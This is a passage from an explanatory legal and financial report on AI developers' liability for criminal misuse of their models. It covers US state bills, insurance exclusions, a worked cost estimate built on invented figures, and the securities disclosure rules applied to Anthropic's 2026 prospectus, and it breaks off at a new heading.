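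OpenAI supported the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought it was unlikely to pass because it was so weak on corporate liability, and the article called its standard a "very low" bar. Only intentional or reckless conduct would disqualify a developer, so a negligent developer could still qualify for protection from liability. A rival bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

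SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) is the bill's transfer to a committee on AI and social media on February 18, and PPC Land reported an April 24 committee deadline. In July, Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315, a safety and transparency law. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes the law, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and adds annual outside audits from 2028.

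### What transparency laws give victims

Illinois's SB 315 doesn't let victims sue over violations. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency enforce it, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. McDermott compares it to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Those two laws let the state seek penalties, but they don't compensate victims or give them a new claim for their injuries.

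These laws don't shield developers from ordinary tort suits either, and they may give plaintiffs evidence. If a developer said in its framework that it tested every model for a certain danger and then skipped the test, a plaintiff could use that statement to show what reasonable care required. The man in the brake case would probably gain little from this, because the frameworks mainly cover catastrophic risks, not the sabotage of one car.

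### Federal preemption

Preemption is the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. The AI LEAD Act would preempt state law only where the two conflict, and it would let states give stronger protection. Other federal proposals would remove claims. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some civil suits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used a model to serve a client. The developer would first have to publish technical information about the model. The bill wouldn't affect the victim's claim in the brake case, because the saboteur was not serving a client.

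The proposals to stop states from regulating AI are harder to interpret. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The moratorium exempted some laws that treat AI and other technology the same way. Tort law might have been exempt, since the same general rules govern negligence claims against truck makers and AI developers.

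In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress prevent states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The brake case is very close to this situation. "Penalise" might mean only fines, or it might include damages that a jury awards to a victim. The White House also wanted states to keep enforcing generally applicable laws, so a court could read a statute based on these recommendations either way. Congress could avoid years of litigation by specifying in the statute whether it covers private tort suits.

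### The case for and against a shield

A developer without a liability shield may face juries in 50 states applying different rules to a technology that changes every few months. Jurors see the person who was hurt but not the small developers and useful features that heavy liability could drive from the market, whereas a legislature can consider both. A legislature can also limit liability for companies that take specific safety measures, which gives them a clearer standard to meet than "reasonable care".

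Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, argues that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc. A rulebook doesn't by itself compensate people who are harmed. Van Sparrentak replies to Kokalari that when a phone charger explodes in someone's house, "we never call it innovative". The comparison fits a chatbot that malfunctions better than one that a criminal misuses.

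One argument against liability shields is that they can weaken a developer's incentive to buy safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard prevents an average of $50 million of harm a year, so a developer that would have to pay for the disaster has a good reason to buy it. If a shield required only that the developer publish reports and avoid recklessness, the developer might skip the safeguard to save $20 million a year. Reputation and regulation would still give it some reason to be careful.

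Liability is a weaker incentive for a company that can't pay the full damages. In the same example, a company worth $3 billion could lose at most $3 billion in a $10 billion disaster. The safeguard would therefore save it at most 0.5% of $3 billion, or $15 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs. Small developers may do too little to prevent the largest disasters even without a liability shield. But this is a better argument for compulsory insurance or direct regulation than for excusing large developers that could pay.

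The conditions for a liability shield can also go out of date. A legislature might require the best safeguards of 2026 and not update the law for ten years, whereas a jury in a negligence case can consider what a careful developer would have done at the time. Lawsuits also reveal internal documents, as the Tumbler Ridge cases may soon do. If a shield ends a case before the parties exchange evidence, the public may never learn what the company knew.

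A law can shield companies from liability and still compensate victims. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving vaccine makers out of the market, Congress protected them from many claims and created a fund for injured people, paid for by a tax on each dose. A similar scheme for AI could charge developers according to how much people use their models. It would be harder to run, because a vaccine causes a fairly short list of known injuries, while a general-purpose model could contribute to almost any crime. Somebody would still have to decide whether the model had made a difference. SB 3444 offered victims no fund, so people hurt in the largest disasters would have had to rely on insurance, charity, the government or whatever the criminal could pay.

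## Estimating the cost of misuse claims: a worked example

A developer without a liability shield will want to know roughly what misuse claims could cost it each year. The usual starting point is the expected cost, which is the average bill over many imagined repeats of the same year. For one kind of claim:

expected cost = number of claims × chance of paying × average payment

The chance of paying covers settlements as well as verdicts, and the average payment includes only claims that the developer pays. If ten people sue, the developer pays one in five of them, and payments average $1 million, the expected cost is 10 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $2 million.

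Analysts can easily discount a claim twice by mistake. A plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning $10 million at trial might settle for $3 million, which already reflects the risk of losing. An analyst who multiplied the $3 million by 30% again would value the claim at $900,000.

### A one-year estimate

No AI developer appears to have published figures like these, so every input in the table is invented. The imaginary developer hosts a general-purpose model and is about as large as Anthropic.

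| Type of claim | Invented inputs | Expected cost in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine suits | 40 suits × 30% chance of paying × $5 million | $60 million |
| Mass-casualty events | 0.5 events × 50 claimants × 20% chance of paying × $3 million | $15 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% chance of the event × 20% chance of paying × $100 billion | $20 million |
| Total | | $95 million |

A routine suit, like the brake case, involves one victim or a few. A mass-casualty event is an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge, at an assumed rate of one every two years. The average payment is lower in this category because some claimants will have only minor injuries. A catastrophe might be an attack with a biological weapon, or one that shuts down a large part of the power grid.

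Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Doubling that gives about $32.6 billion a year, so $95 million would be about 0.3% of annual revenue. Doubling probably understates the full year because Anthropic is growing fast.

The total is sensitive to the annual chance of a catastrophe, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. If that chance is 1% instead of 0.1%, the catastrophe line rises to $200 million and the total to $275 million. Experience won't settle which figure is right, because a developer would get through ten years without a catastrophe about 99% of the time at 0.1% and about 90% of the time at 1%.

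The $20 million on that line is an annual average. The developer would pay nothing in 4,999 years out of 5,000 and owe $100 billion in the other.

The $100 billion figure comes from a source that is not very firm, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, the report estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage and trillions in wider economic losses. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the figure as a risk scenario, so it is an estimate of how bad such an event could be, not how likely it is. Some people in the industry think warnings like AIUC's are overblown and meant to sell new policies.

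### When one ruling decides many suits

Routine suits cost $60 million a year on average, but the bill in any one year could be very different. Suppose first that the outcomes of the 40 suits are independent. The developer would pay out on 12 of them on average, and on between 6 and 18 in about 98% of years. Its bill in those years would be between $30 million and $90 million, a range that a finance department can budget for.

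Now suppose that one ruling on a shared legal question, such as whether a hosted chatbot is a product, decides all 40 suits. The developer has a 30% chance of paying $200 million (40 × $5 million) and a 70% chance of paying nothing. The average cost is still $60 million, but a developer that set aside that amount would be $140 million short if it lost.

Most litigation falls between these extremes. A ruling for the plaintiffs might raise their chance of success to 50%, and a ruling against them might cut it to 10%. If both outcomes were equally likely, the average chance would still be 30%, but the expected cost would be $100 million if the plaintiffs won the ruling and $20 million if they lost it. The coordinated ChatGPT cases in California probably fall in between too, because Judge Schulman can decide common questions for the whole group, but each plaintiff will still have to prove causation.

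Claims are also correlated because one attack can have many victims. As of September 4, 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to users or people around them (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The Tumbler Ridge attack accounted for 37 of them. If one ruling on duty decided every claim from such an attack, the mass-casualty line in the table would amount to a 10% chance each year of owing $150 million and a 90% chance of owing nothing.

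Some rulings would affect the whole industry. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report on AI insurance by the research organisation RAND. The report calls a decision that makes a widespread practice grounds for suing many companies at once a "legal shock". One example would be a ruling that failing to monitor a hosted model is negligent. Buying shares in five developers to spread the risk would give an investor little protection against such a ruling.

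### Losses with no typical size

An average payment of $5 million is a useful summary if most payments are near that amount. AI losses so far have varied far more than that. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists examples ranging from the C$812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's false information to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Those are very different kinds of claim, and misuse claims alone might vary less. But they could easily include both a modest settlement with a stalking victim and a verdict for a dozen families.

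Statisticians often describe losses like these with a Pareto distribution, in which a few losses are far larger than the rest. It has a minimum loss, *m*, and an exponent, α. The chance that a loss exceeds some amount *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, so a lower exponent means that huge losses are more common. The mean is *m* × α/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. With a minimum loss of $1 million:

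| Exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of losses above $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 0.6% |
| 1 | $2 million | Infinite | 1% |

Lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.1 barely changes the median claim, so the developer's lawyers would see much the same sort of claim in an ordinary month. But the mean nearly quadruples. With a minimum of $1 million, the estimated cost of routine suits would rise from $36 million (40 × 0.3 × $3 million) to $132 million.

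Past claims give only a rough estimate of the exponent. Suppose the true exponent is 1.3, which makes the mean 4.3 times the minimum, and a developer has 50 resolved claims. The standard method would usually give an estimate between 0.9 and 1.7. At 1.7 the mean is only 2.4 times the minimum, and at 0.9 it is infinite.

When the mean is infinite, each claim is still finite, but the average of past claims never settles at a fixed value, because sooner or later a claim exceeds all the earlier ones combined. A developer can't pay more than it has, so its average payment is finite but depends on its wealth. With an exponent of 1 and a minimum claim of $1 million, the average payment would be about $7.9 million for a developer that could pay at most $1 billion per claim, and about $12.5 million for one that could pay $100 billion.

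### Costs the simple formula leaves out

Developers pay their own lawyers even when they win. At $1 million per routine suit, defence costs would add $40 million, or two-thirds as much as the payments to plaintiffs. Coordinated cases cost less per suit in the early stages because the lawyers share documents and argue common questions once. A case that goes to trial with several experts and thousands of pages of chat logs could cost far more than $1 million.

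Punitive damages are rarer than compensation but can be several times larger. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Suppose one of the 12 routine suits the developer pays out on each year also brings punitive damages of four times the $5 million compensation. That adds $20 million. California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages, so the developer would pay them itself.

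Some claims arrive years after the harm. Californians usually have two years to sue over an injury or death, and the period generally doesn't start for children until they turn 18. Insurers therefore set money aside for past losses that nobody has reported yet. If the 40 suits are four-fifths of those that this year's misuse will eventually cause, another 10 will follow. At the same rates, they would add $15 million in compensation, $10 million in defence costs and $5 million in punitive damages.

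With these additions, the total nearly doubles to $185 million, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. It still leaves out civil penalties like those Florida is seeking, the cost of defending the mass-casualty claims, and revenue lost when customers leave after a scandal. But a payment due in five years costs less in today's money, and insurance may cover part of the bill. A company could accept every number here and still record very little of the total in its accounts, because accounting rules depend mainly on whether a particular loss is probable.

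### Counting suits and banned accounts

Of the 50 or more suits against OpenAI, 37 are over Tumbler Ridge and belong on the mass-casualty line. The other suits, a little over a dozen, built up over about a year, so the total doesn't support an estimate of 40 routine suits a year. Users or their families brought most of these other suits, so they aren't misuse claims like the brake case.

Later filings show how much an estimate depends on which complaints an analyst counts. Bernard and Hendrix list 13 new complaints against OpenAI filed on two days in October. Eight are the state suits over safety claims, and one is a proposed class action about collecting children's data. James Gates's suit over the alleged poisoning is a misuse claim in the strict sense.

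The number of US lawsuits involving generative AI also grew, by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to figures from Testudo, an AI insurance company, cited by CSIS. At that rate, 40 suits one year would become about 95 the next. But most of these suits may not involve misuse. Hinton reports that of 249 generative AI suits in a database RAND examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

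RAND also looked at a database of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 of which concerned misinformation or deepfakes. These are not the harms people sue over most often, so an analyst can't predict the number of lawsuits by multiplying the number of incidents by a fixed rate.

A developer has better data in its own records, including the number of accounts it bans. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but estimating lawsuits from that count requires several other numbers. Suppose a developer bans 800 malicious accounts, and these are 80% of the total, so it misses 200. If one in ten of the missed accounts seriously harms somebody, there are 20 victims. If one victim in 20 finds out which model the attacker used and sues, the developer faces one suit. If the developer had caught only half of the malicious accounts, the same 800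 bans would imply 800 missed accounts and four suits.

An increase in bans could mean more misuse or better detection. To help determine which, a developer could have staff review a random sample of accounts that its systems never flagged, though this would reduce users' privacy. The share of victims who sue is harder to estimate. For hacking, it may be zero so far, but one successful case could change that.

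### What other companies have paid

The Character.AI settlements would be the most relevant comparison for the average payment, but analysts don't know their terms, so they have to use payments from other industries.

Remington's settlement with the families of nine Sandy Hook victims has the most similar facts, since a criminal used the company's product to kill bystanders. Remington was bankrupt, and the families' lawyers said its insurers had paid all the coverage available, so the $73 million settlement, about $8 million per victim, reflects the size of its insurance policies more than the value of the claims. An average of famous settlements will overstate what a typical claim is worth, because it leaves out the suits against gun makers that ended with no payment, many of them due to the federal shield.

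Opioid settlements were much larger. In 2022, Johnson & Johnson and three drug distributors completed a deal to pay states and local governments up to $26 billion. The plaintiffs had paid for treatment and policing during an epidemic that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Criminal misuse of a chatbot has caused nothing on that scale. The settlement's present cost is also lower than the total, because the distributors are paying their share of up to $21 billion over 18 years. In equal instalments at 5% interest, that share is worth about $14 billion at the start.

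The most recent comparison is Meta's settlement with states over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook. The total is $17 billion (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), or up to $17.1 billion according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), which notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

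Meta may pay much less than any of those amounts. Keller (2026) explains in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that Meta committed to at least $12 billion and will pay another $5 billion if the states convince its competitors to make similar commitments. TikTok's settlement with Alabama a month later has a similar structure, with $116.2 million up front and $183.8 million more if enough other attorneys general settle. An analyst has to estimate the probability that the conditional part will be paid. At 50%, the expected cost of Meta's deal with the states would be about $14.5 billion.

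The guaranteed $12 billion is about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The same share of Anthropic's annualised revenue would be nearly $2 billion, about 20 times the $95 million estimate. But Meta was settling claims over many years of its own conduct towards an enormous number of children. The states accused it of deceiving the public and collecting data illegally, and didn't have to show that a criminal had used Instagram to hurt anyone. The settlement is a better guide to what OpenAI might pay the nine states now suing it than to the cost of misuse claims.

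Some commentators compared Meta's deal with the 1998 agreement in which cigarette companies promised states more than $200 billion. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, rejects the comparison because Meta's algorithms, unlike cigarettes, profile individual users and keep changing. Misuse claims also differ from the cigarette cases because cigarettes harm people who smoke them as the maker intended, while only a small fraction of a chatbot's users are trying to hurt someone.

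Meta said in a court filing that penalties in the case then at trial could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts told the Associated Press was unlikely, if not impossible. Even $17.1 billion is about 1.2% of that. The case shows that multiplying a statutory maximum by the number of users, as in the $10 billion figure for Florida's suit, produces a ceiling and is close to useless as a forecast.

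### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers make a living from this kind of estimate, so what they are willing to sell is evidence in its own right.

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers covered AI losses because nothing in the policy excluded them, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the industry's standard forms, introduced an optional exclusion for commercial general liability policies, which pay when a business injures an outsider or damages their property. The exclusion applies to injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which is broad enough to include the brake case.

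More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose coverage because of an allegation alone. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file for, and AIG has said it has no plans to use its own. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August, but RAND found that most insurers had taken no position. A developer whose policy doesn't mention AI may be covered, but it may have to sue its insurer to find out.

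A few specialist companies cover AI risks explicitly. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Even AIUC's maximum would not pay for the imaginary developer's routine suits in an average year.

Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although one person said the real figure was significantly lower. In the worked example, $300 million would cover the year in which one ruling went against the developer in all 40 suits, but only 0.3% of a $100 billion catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

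OpenAI has also considered insuring itself by setting aside investors' money, perhaps in a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can keep money available for claims, but unless it buys reinsurance from outsiders, OpenAI's shareholders would still bear every loss.

Insurance premiums would be the most informative evidence. If an insurer charged $2 million a year for $50 million of coverage, it would presumably expect to pay out less than $2 million a year on average, which implies less than a 4% annual chance of paying the full limit. But insurers usually negotiate these premiums privately. There is better information about demand. CSIS cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in which more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI coverage. This shows that buyers are worried, but it is weak evidence of how large their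 losses will be.

Insurers are used to large losses, but they need some basis for estimating them and need them not to arrive all at once. The big insurers may therefore have retreated from AI for reasons other than the expected cost of claims. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of a claim. If the claims are independent, it pays about ten a year. If every customer relies on the same hosted model and the claims come from a flaw in it, the insurer might pay nothing for 99 years and then 1,000 claims in a single year. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

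Insurers also know much less than their customers about how those customers use AI. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability and found that it failed three outright, including those for the largest possible loss and for how much the insurer can find out about the risk. A developer could get better terms by showing an insurer its ban rates and safety test results, but those documents might later help a plaintiff.

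In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that silent coverage already exists, and that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of explicit coverage and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that a flaw in a widely used model could hit thousands of customers at once.

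Both could be right about different lines of the estimate. Routine suits will produce a record of claims that insurers can price, much as data breaches did. Catastrophes won't produce a usable record unless many occur, and by then the harm would matter far more than the price of insurance. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that coverage with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. That would greatly change the market for mass-casualty claims, but a $5 billion policy would still cover only a twentieth of a $100 billion disaster.

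### Charging for disasters in advance

The $95 million estimate assumes that the developer could pay $100 billion. If it could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected cost for a catastrophe would fall from $20 million to $2 million, and the total to $77 million. The danger to the public would be the same, and victims would bear the other $90 billion. An estimate for shareholders can therefore be accurate and still leave out most of the expected harm.

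Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, offers a way to close this gap in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters so large that nobody could collect compensation. He would have courts charge developers for that risk in advance by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases, where the developer can still pay.

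Weil would also make developers strictly liable for some AI harms, so in this example we assume that the developer would lose a suit over any catastrophe it causes. A 0.1% annual chance of leaving $90 billion unpaid is an expected loss to the public of $90 million a year. Spread over the 12 routine suits the developer pays each year, that comes to $7.5 million in punitive damages per suit, on top of $5 million in compensation.

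However, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the article, Weil limits the charge to harms correlated with the uninsurable risk rather than spreading it evenly. In the comments, he explains that this depends on whether the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger danger. If someone used a simple jailbreak to get a murder plan from a model, better defences against jailbreaks might also stop someone from getting help with a weapon, but an age check probably wouldn't. If only six of the 12 suits qualified, each would carry $15 million.

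Current US law is an obstacle to such awards because punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil acknowledges that courts have never based them on harm that might have happened but didn't. He thinks legislation is the more likely route, but even a statute might conflict with the Constitution. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and people whom a future disaster might injure are even further removed from it. The awards could also be too large. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1%, the charge would rise to $75 million in each of 12 suits, or 15 times the compensation, well beyond the range the Court suggested in *State Farm*.

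A bankrupt firm cannot pay for a disaster, which is a problem for any plan that relies on liability. Weil accepts this, so he would collect the money before any disaster, through punitive damages for smaller, related accidents. He concedes that this wouldn't work well if developers expected such accidents to be rare. He also sees a danger that developers would concentrate on preventing those accidents without making a disaster much less likely.

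Bankruptcy also limits the advance payments. If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, they would total $900 million a year, which a developer with $500 million in assets could not pay.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. He was still proposing this in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February. A developer could release a powerful model only if an insurer agreed to cover it at an affordable price, so the insurer, a more cautious company, would share the decision. Given the limits that insurers now offer, a requirement to carry $10 billion of coverage would probably amount to a ban. Weil's supporters might welcome a ban on the most dangerous models, but the requirement would also stop developers whose models were safe but who couldn't prove it to an insurer.

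CSIS suggests that the government prepare to cover the largest losses, as it has done for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That would ensure that victims got paid, but it would also move the cost of the worst disasters from developers to taxpayers unless the government charged developers for the protection. To set that charge, the government would need its own estimate of how likely those disasters are.

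Van der Merwe and colleagues, whose work on negligence came up in the brake case, see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers create risks for other people. His case is strong for routine suits, because courts can measure the harm after it happens instead of predicting it. For catastrophes, the punitive damages he proposes would depend on the same guess as the last line of the estimate, so a jury that chose 1% instead of 0.1% would make the award ten times larger.

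## Anthropic's prospectus and the rules behind it

People who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 had to guess what misuse of its models might cost the company. Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, in June and made the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on October 26. It then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press. US law specifies in detail what a company must tell buyers, but a company can comply with most of it without estimating the cost of claims that nobody has brought yet.

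### What the SEC requires outside the accounts

Regulation S-K is the SEC's list of what a company must disclose apart from its financial statements. Item 105 covers risk factors, which describe what could make the investment lose value. The company must group the material risks under headings and explain how each one affects the company. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front. It doesn't have to say how likely a risk is, what it would cost or which risks matter most. A warning that misuse "could" lead to liability can therefore be enough, so long as it isn't misleading.

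Item 103 requires a company to disclose material pending lawsuits, other than routine ones, and proceedings it knows a government authority is contemplating. The company must give the court, the date, the main parties, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. It can leave out a claim for damages worth no more than 10% of its current assets, meaning cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year. When applying that limit, it must add together the amounts claimed in suits that raise largely the same issues.

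That threshold is very high for a rich company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. If all of that counts as current assets, Item 103 would let the company leave out a group of similar damages claims worth up to about $13 billion. Losing all 40 routine suits in the worked example would cost the developer $200 million.

Item 303 requires management to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's revenue, income or access to cash. The SEC treats "reasonably likely" as a lower threshold than "more likely than not" but a higher one than "remote". If several large customers had told a developer that they would leave unless it fixed its safeguards, the developer would probably have to discuss that. A general worry that somebody might misuse the model is less clearly covered.

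These requirements mostly date from revisions in 2020. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, asked for comments on a broader rewrite of Regulation S-K, so companies that go public later may face different requirements.

### When a possible loss reaches the accounts

The financial statements in a prospectus follow accounting rules instead. Accounting standard ASC 450-20 governs loss contingencies, which are possible losses from something that has already happened, such as an injury that led to a lawsuit. What the company must do depends on how likely it thinks the loss is:

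| Chance of a loss | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Probable (likely to happen) | Record the loss in its accounts if it can reasonably estimate the amount |
| Reasonably possible (more than remote, less than likely) | Describe the matter, and either estimate the loss or a range, or state that it can't |
| Remote (a slight chance) | Usually nothing |

The standard gives no percentages, though many accountants treat about 70% or more as probable. If a loss is probable but the company can estimate only a range, and no figure in the range is a better estimate than any other, it records the lowest.

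In the worked example, each of the 40 routine suits had a 30% chance of costing the developer $5 million. None of those losses is probable, so the developer would record nothing, although it should expect to pay about $60 million. If a court then ruled against it on a question common to all the suits, the chance of losing each one would rise to 80%. If the developer's lawyers think each suit would settle for between $3 million and $8 million, the developer would immediately have to go from recording nothing to recording at least $120 million.

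Two features of the standard keep most misuse claims out of the accounts. A company can't record a loss for future misuse, even if it is confident that some will happen, because that is a general business risk. And if a victim has shown no sign of making a claim, the company needn't disclose the possibility unless it thinks that the victim probably will claim and that the company has a reasonable chance of losing. No victim of hacking through a hosted model appears to have sued the developer, so Anthropic could reasonably decide that a claim from, for example, a retailer robbed by ShinyHunters affiliates isn't probable, and leave it out.

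Anthropic's copyright case shows how suddenly an uncertain liability can become a specific sum. Authors sued the company in 2024. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training a model on books was fair use, but that Anthropic would have to stand trial for downloading millions of them from pirate libraries. By early September it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully copies, so the theoretical maximum was around $75 billion. A few months before the settlement, an accountant could have defended almost any estimate from zero to $75 billion, or a decision to give no estimate.

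### Small chances of very large losses

All of these rules depend on materiality, the test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. The leading case on events that may never happen is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although it was. Shareholders who had sold their shares before the company announced the merger sued. Basic argued that merger talks didn't matter to investors until the parties had agreed on a price and structure. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on how probable the event is, balanced against how large it would be for the company as a whole.

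The invented catastrophe in the worked example had a 0.1% chance of happening each year and, if it happened, a 20% chance of making the developer pay $100 billion. Its expected cost of $20 million a year looks trivial next to Anthropic's revenue, which was about $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The Court described a balance but gave no formula, and a reasonable investor might also care about the size of the possible bill. Paying $100 billion would use up about three-quarters of the money that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has.

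A tail risk like this can be material under *Basic* and still appear only among the risk factors. It isn't a loss contingency under ASC 450-20 because the event hasn't happened yet. A 0.1% chance isn't "reasonably likely" under Item 303, and the SEC has said that *Basic*'s balancing test doesn't apply to that item. Risk factors don't have to include numbers, so the prospectus can leave out an estimate for the risk with the largest possible cost.

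### Who pays for a misleading prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it omitted a material fact that the rules required, or one needed to keep the other statements from misleading. As in strict product liability, investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was careless. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

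Damages are roughly the difference between what an investor paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares were worth when the investor sold or sued. The company can reduce them by proving that something else caused the price to fall. On Anthropic's 980 million shares, each dollar of decline per share that it couldn't prove had another cause would cost it up to $980 million. That is about ten times what the imaginary developer expects to pay in a year for misuse itself. Investors must also be able to trace their shares to the registration statement, which gets harder once insiders start selling their own shares.

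In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that protects companies from many suits over their forecasts if they label them as forecasts and include meaningful warnings, but it doesn't apply to initial public offerings. If Anthropic had told investors to expect misuse claims of $95 million a year and the bill turned out to be $2 billion, it would have had to rely on other defenses. Courts often find that specific warnings beside a forecast keep it from misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court also held that a sincere opinion isn't untrue just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion.

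A company that published its estimate along with its inputs and their weaknesses would probably be fairly safe under those decisions. Most lawyers would still advise a client to publish no number, since investors can't sue over a forecast the company never made. *Omnicare* makes that advice riskier to follow if the company has an estimate in its files. An investor who read that the company "cannot estimate" its losses, and later learned that its finance team had estimated them, would have a good argument that the statement was misleading.

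### Warning about things that have already happened

A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In March 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, had previously told investors that such problems could harm its business, and in its next two quarterly reports it said that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that investors could sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

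The same court went a little further in a 2023 decision about Facebook. The company had warned in its 2016 annual report that improper use of its users' data could hurt its reputation. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained such data improperly. Facebook argued that the warning was about damage to its business, which hadn't happened yet. The court let the claim proceed because the warning presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court heard argument in November 2024 and then dismissed the case without deciding it. Some other courts are more lenient because they think readers understand risk factors to be about the future, but the Ninth Circuit's decisions are binding in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based.

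Investors in the Alphabet and Facebook cases sued under a different law, which, unlike Section 11, required them to show that the company had acted deliberately or recklessly.

### What Anthropic told investors

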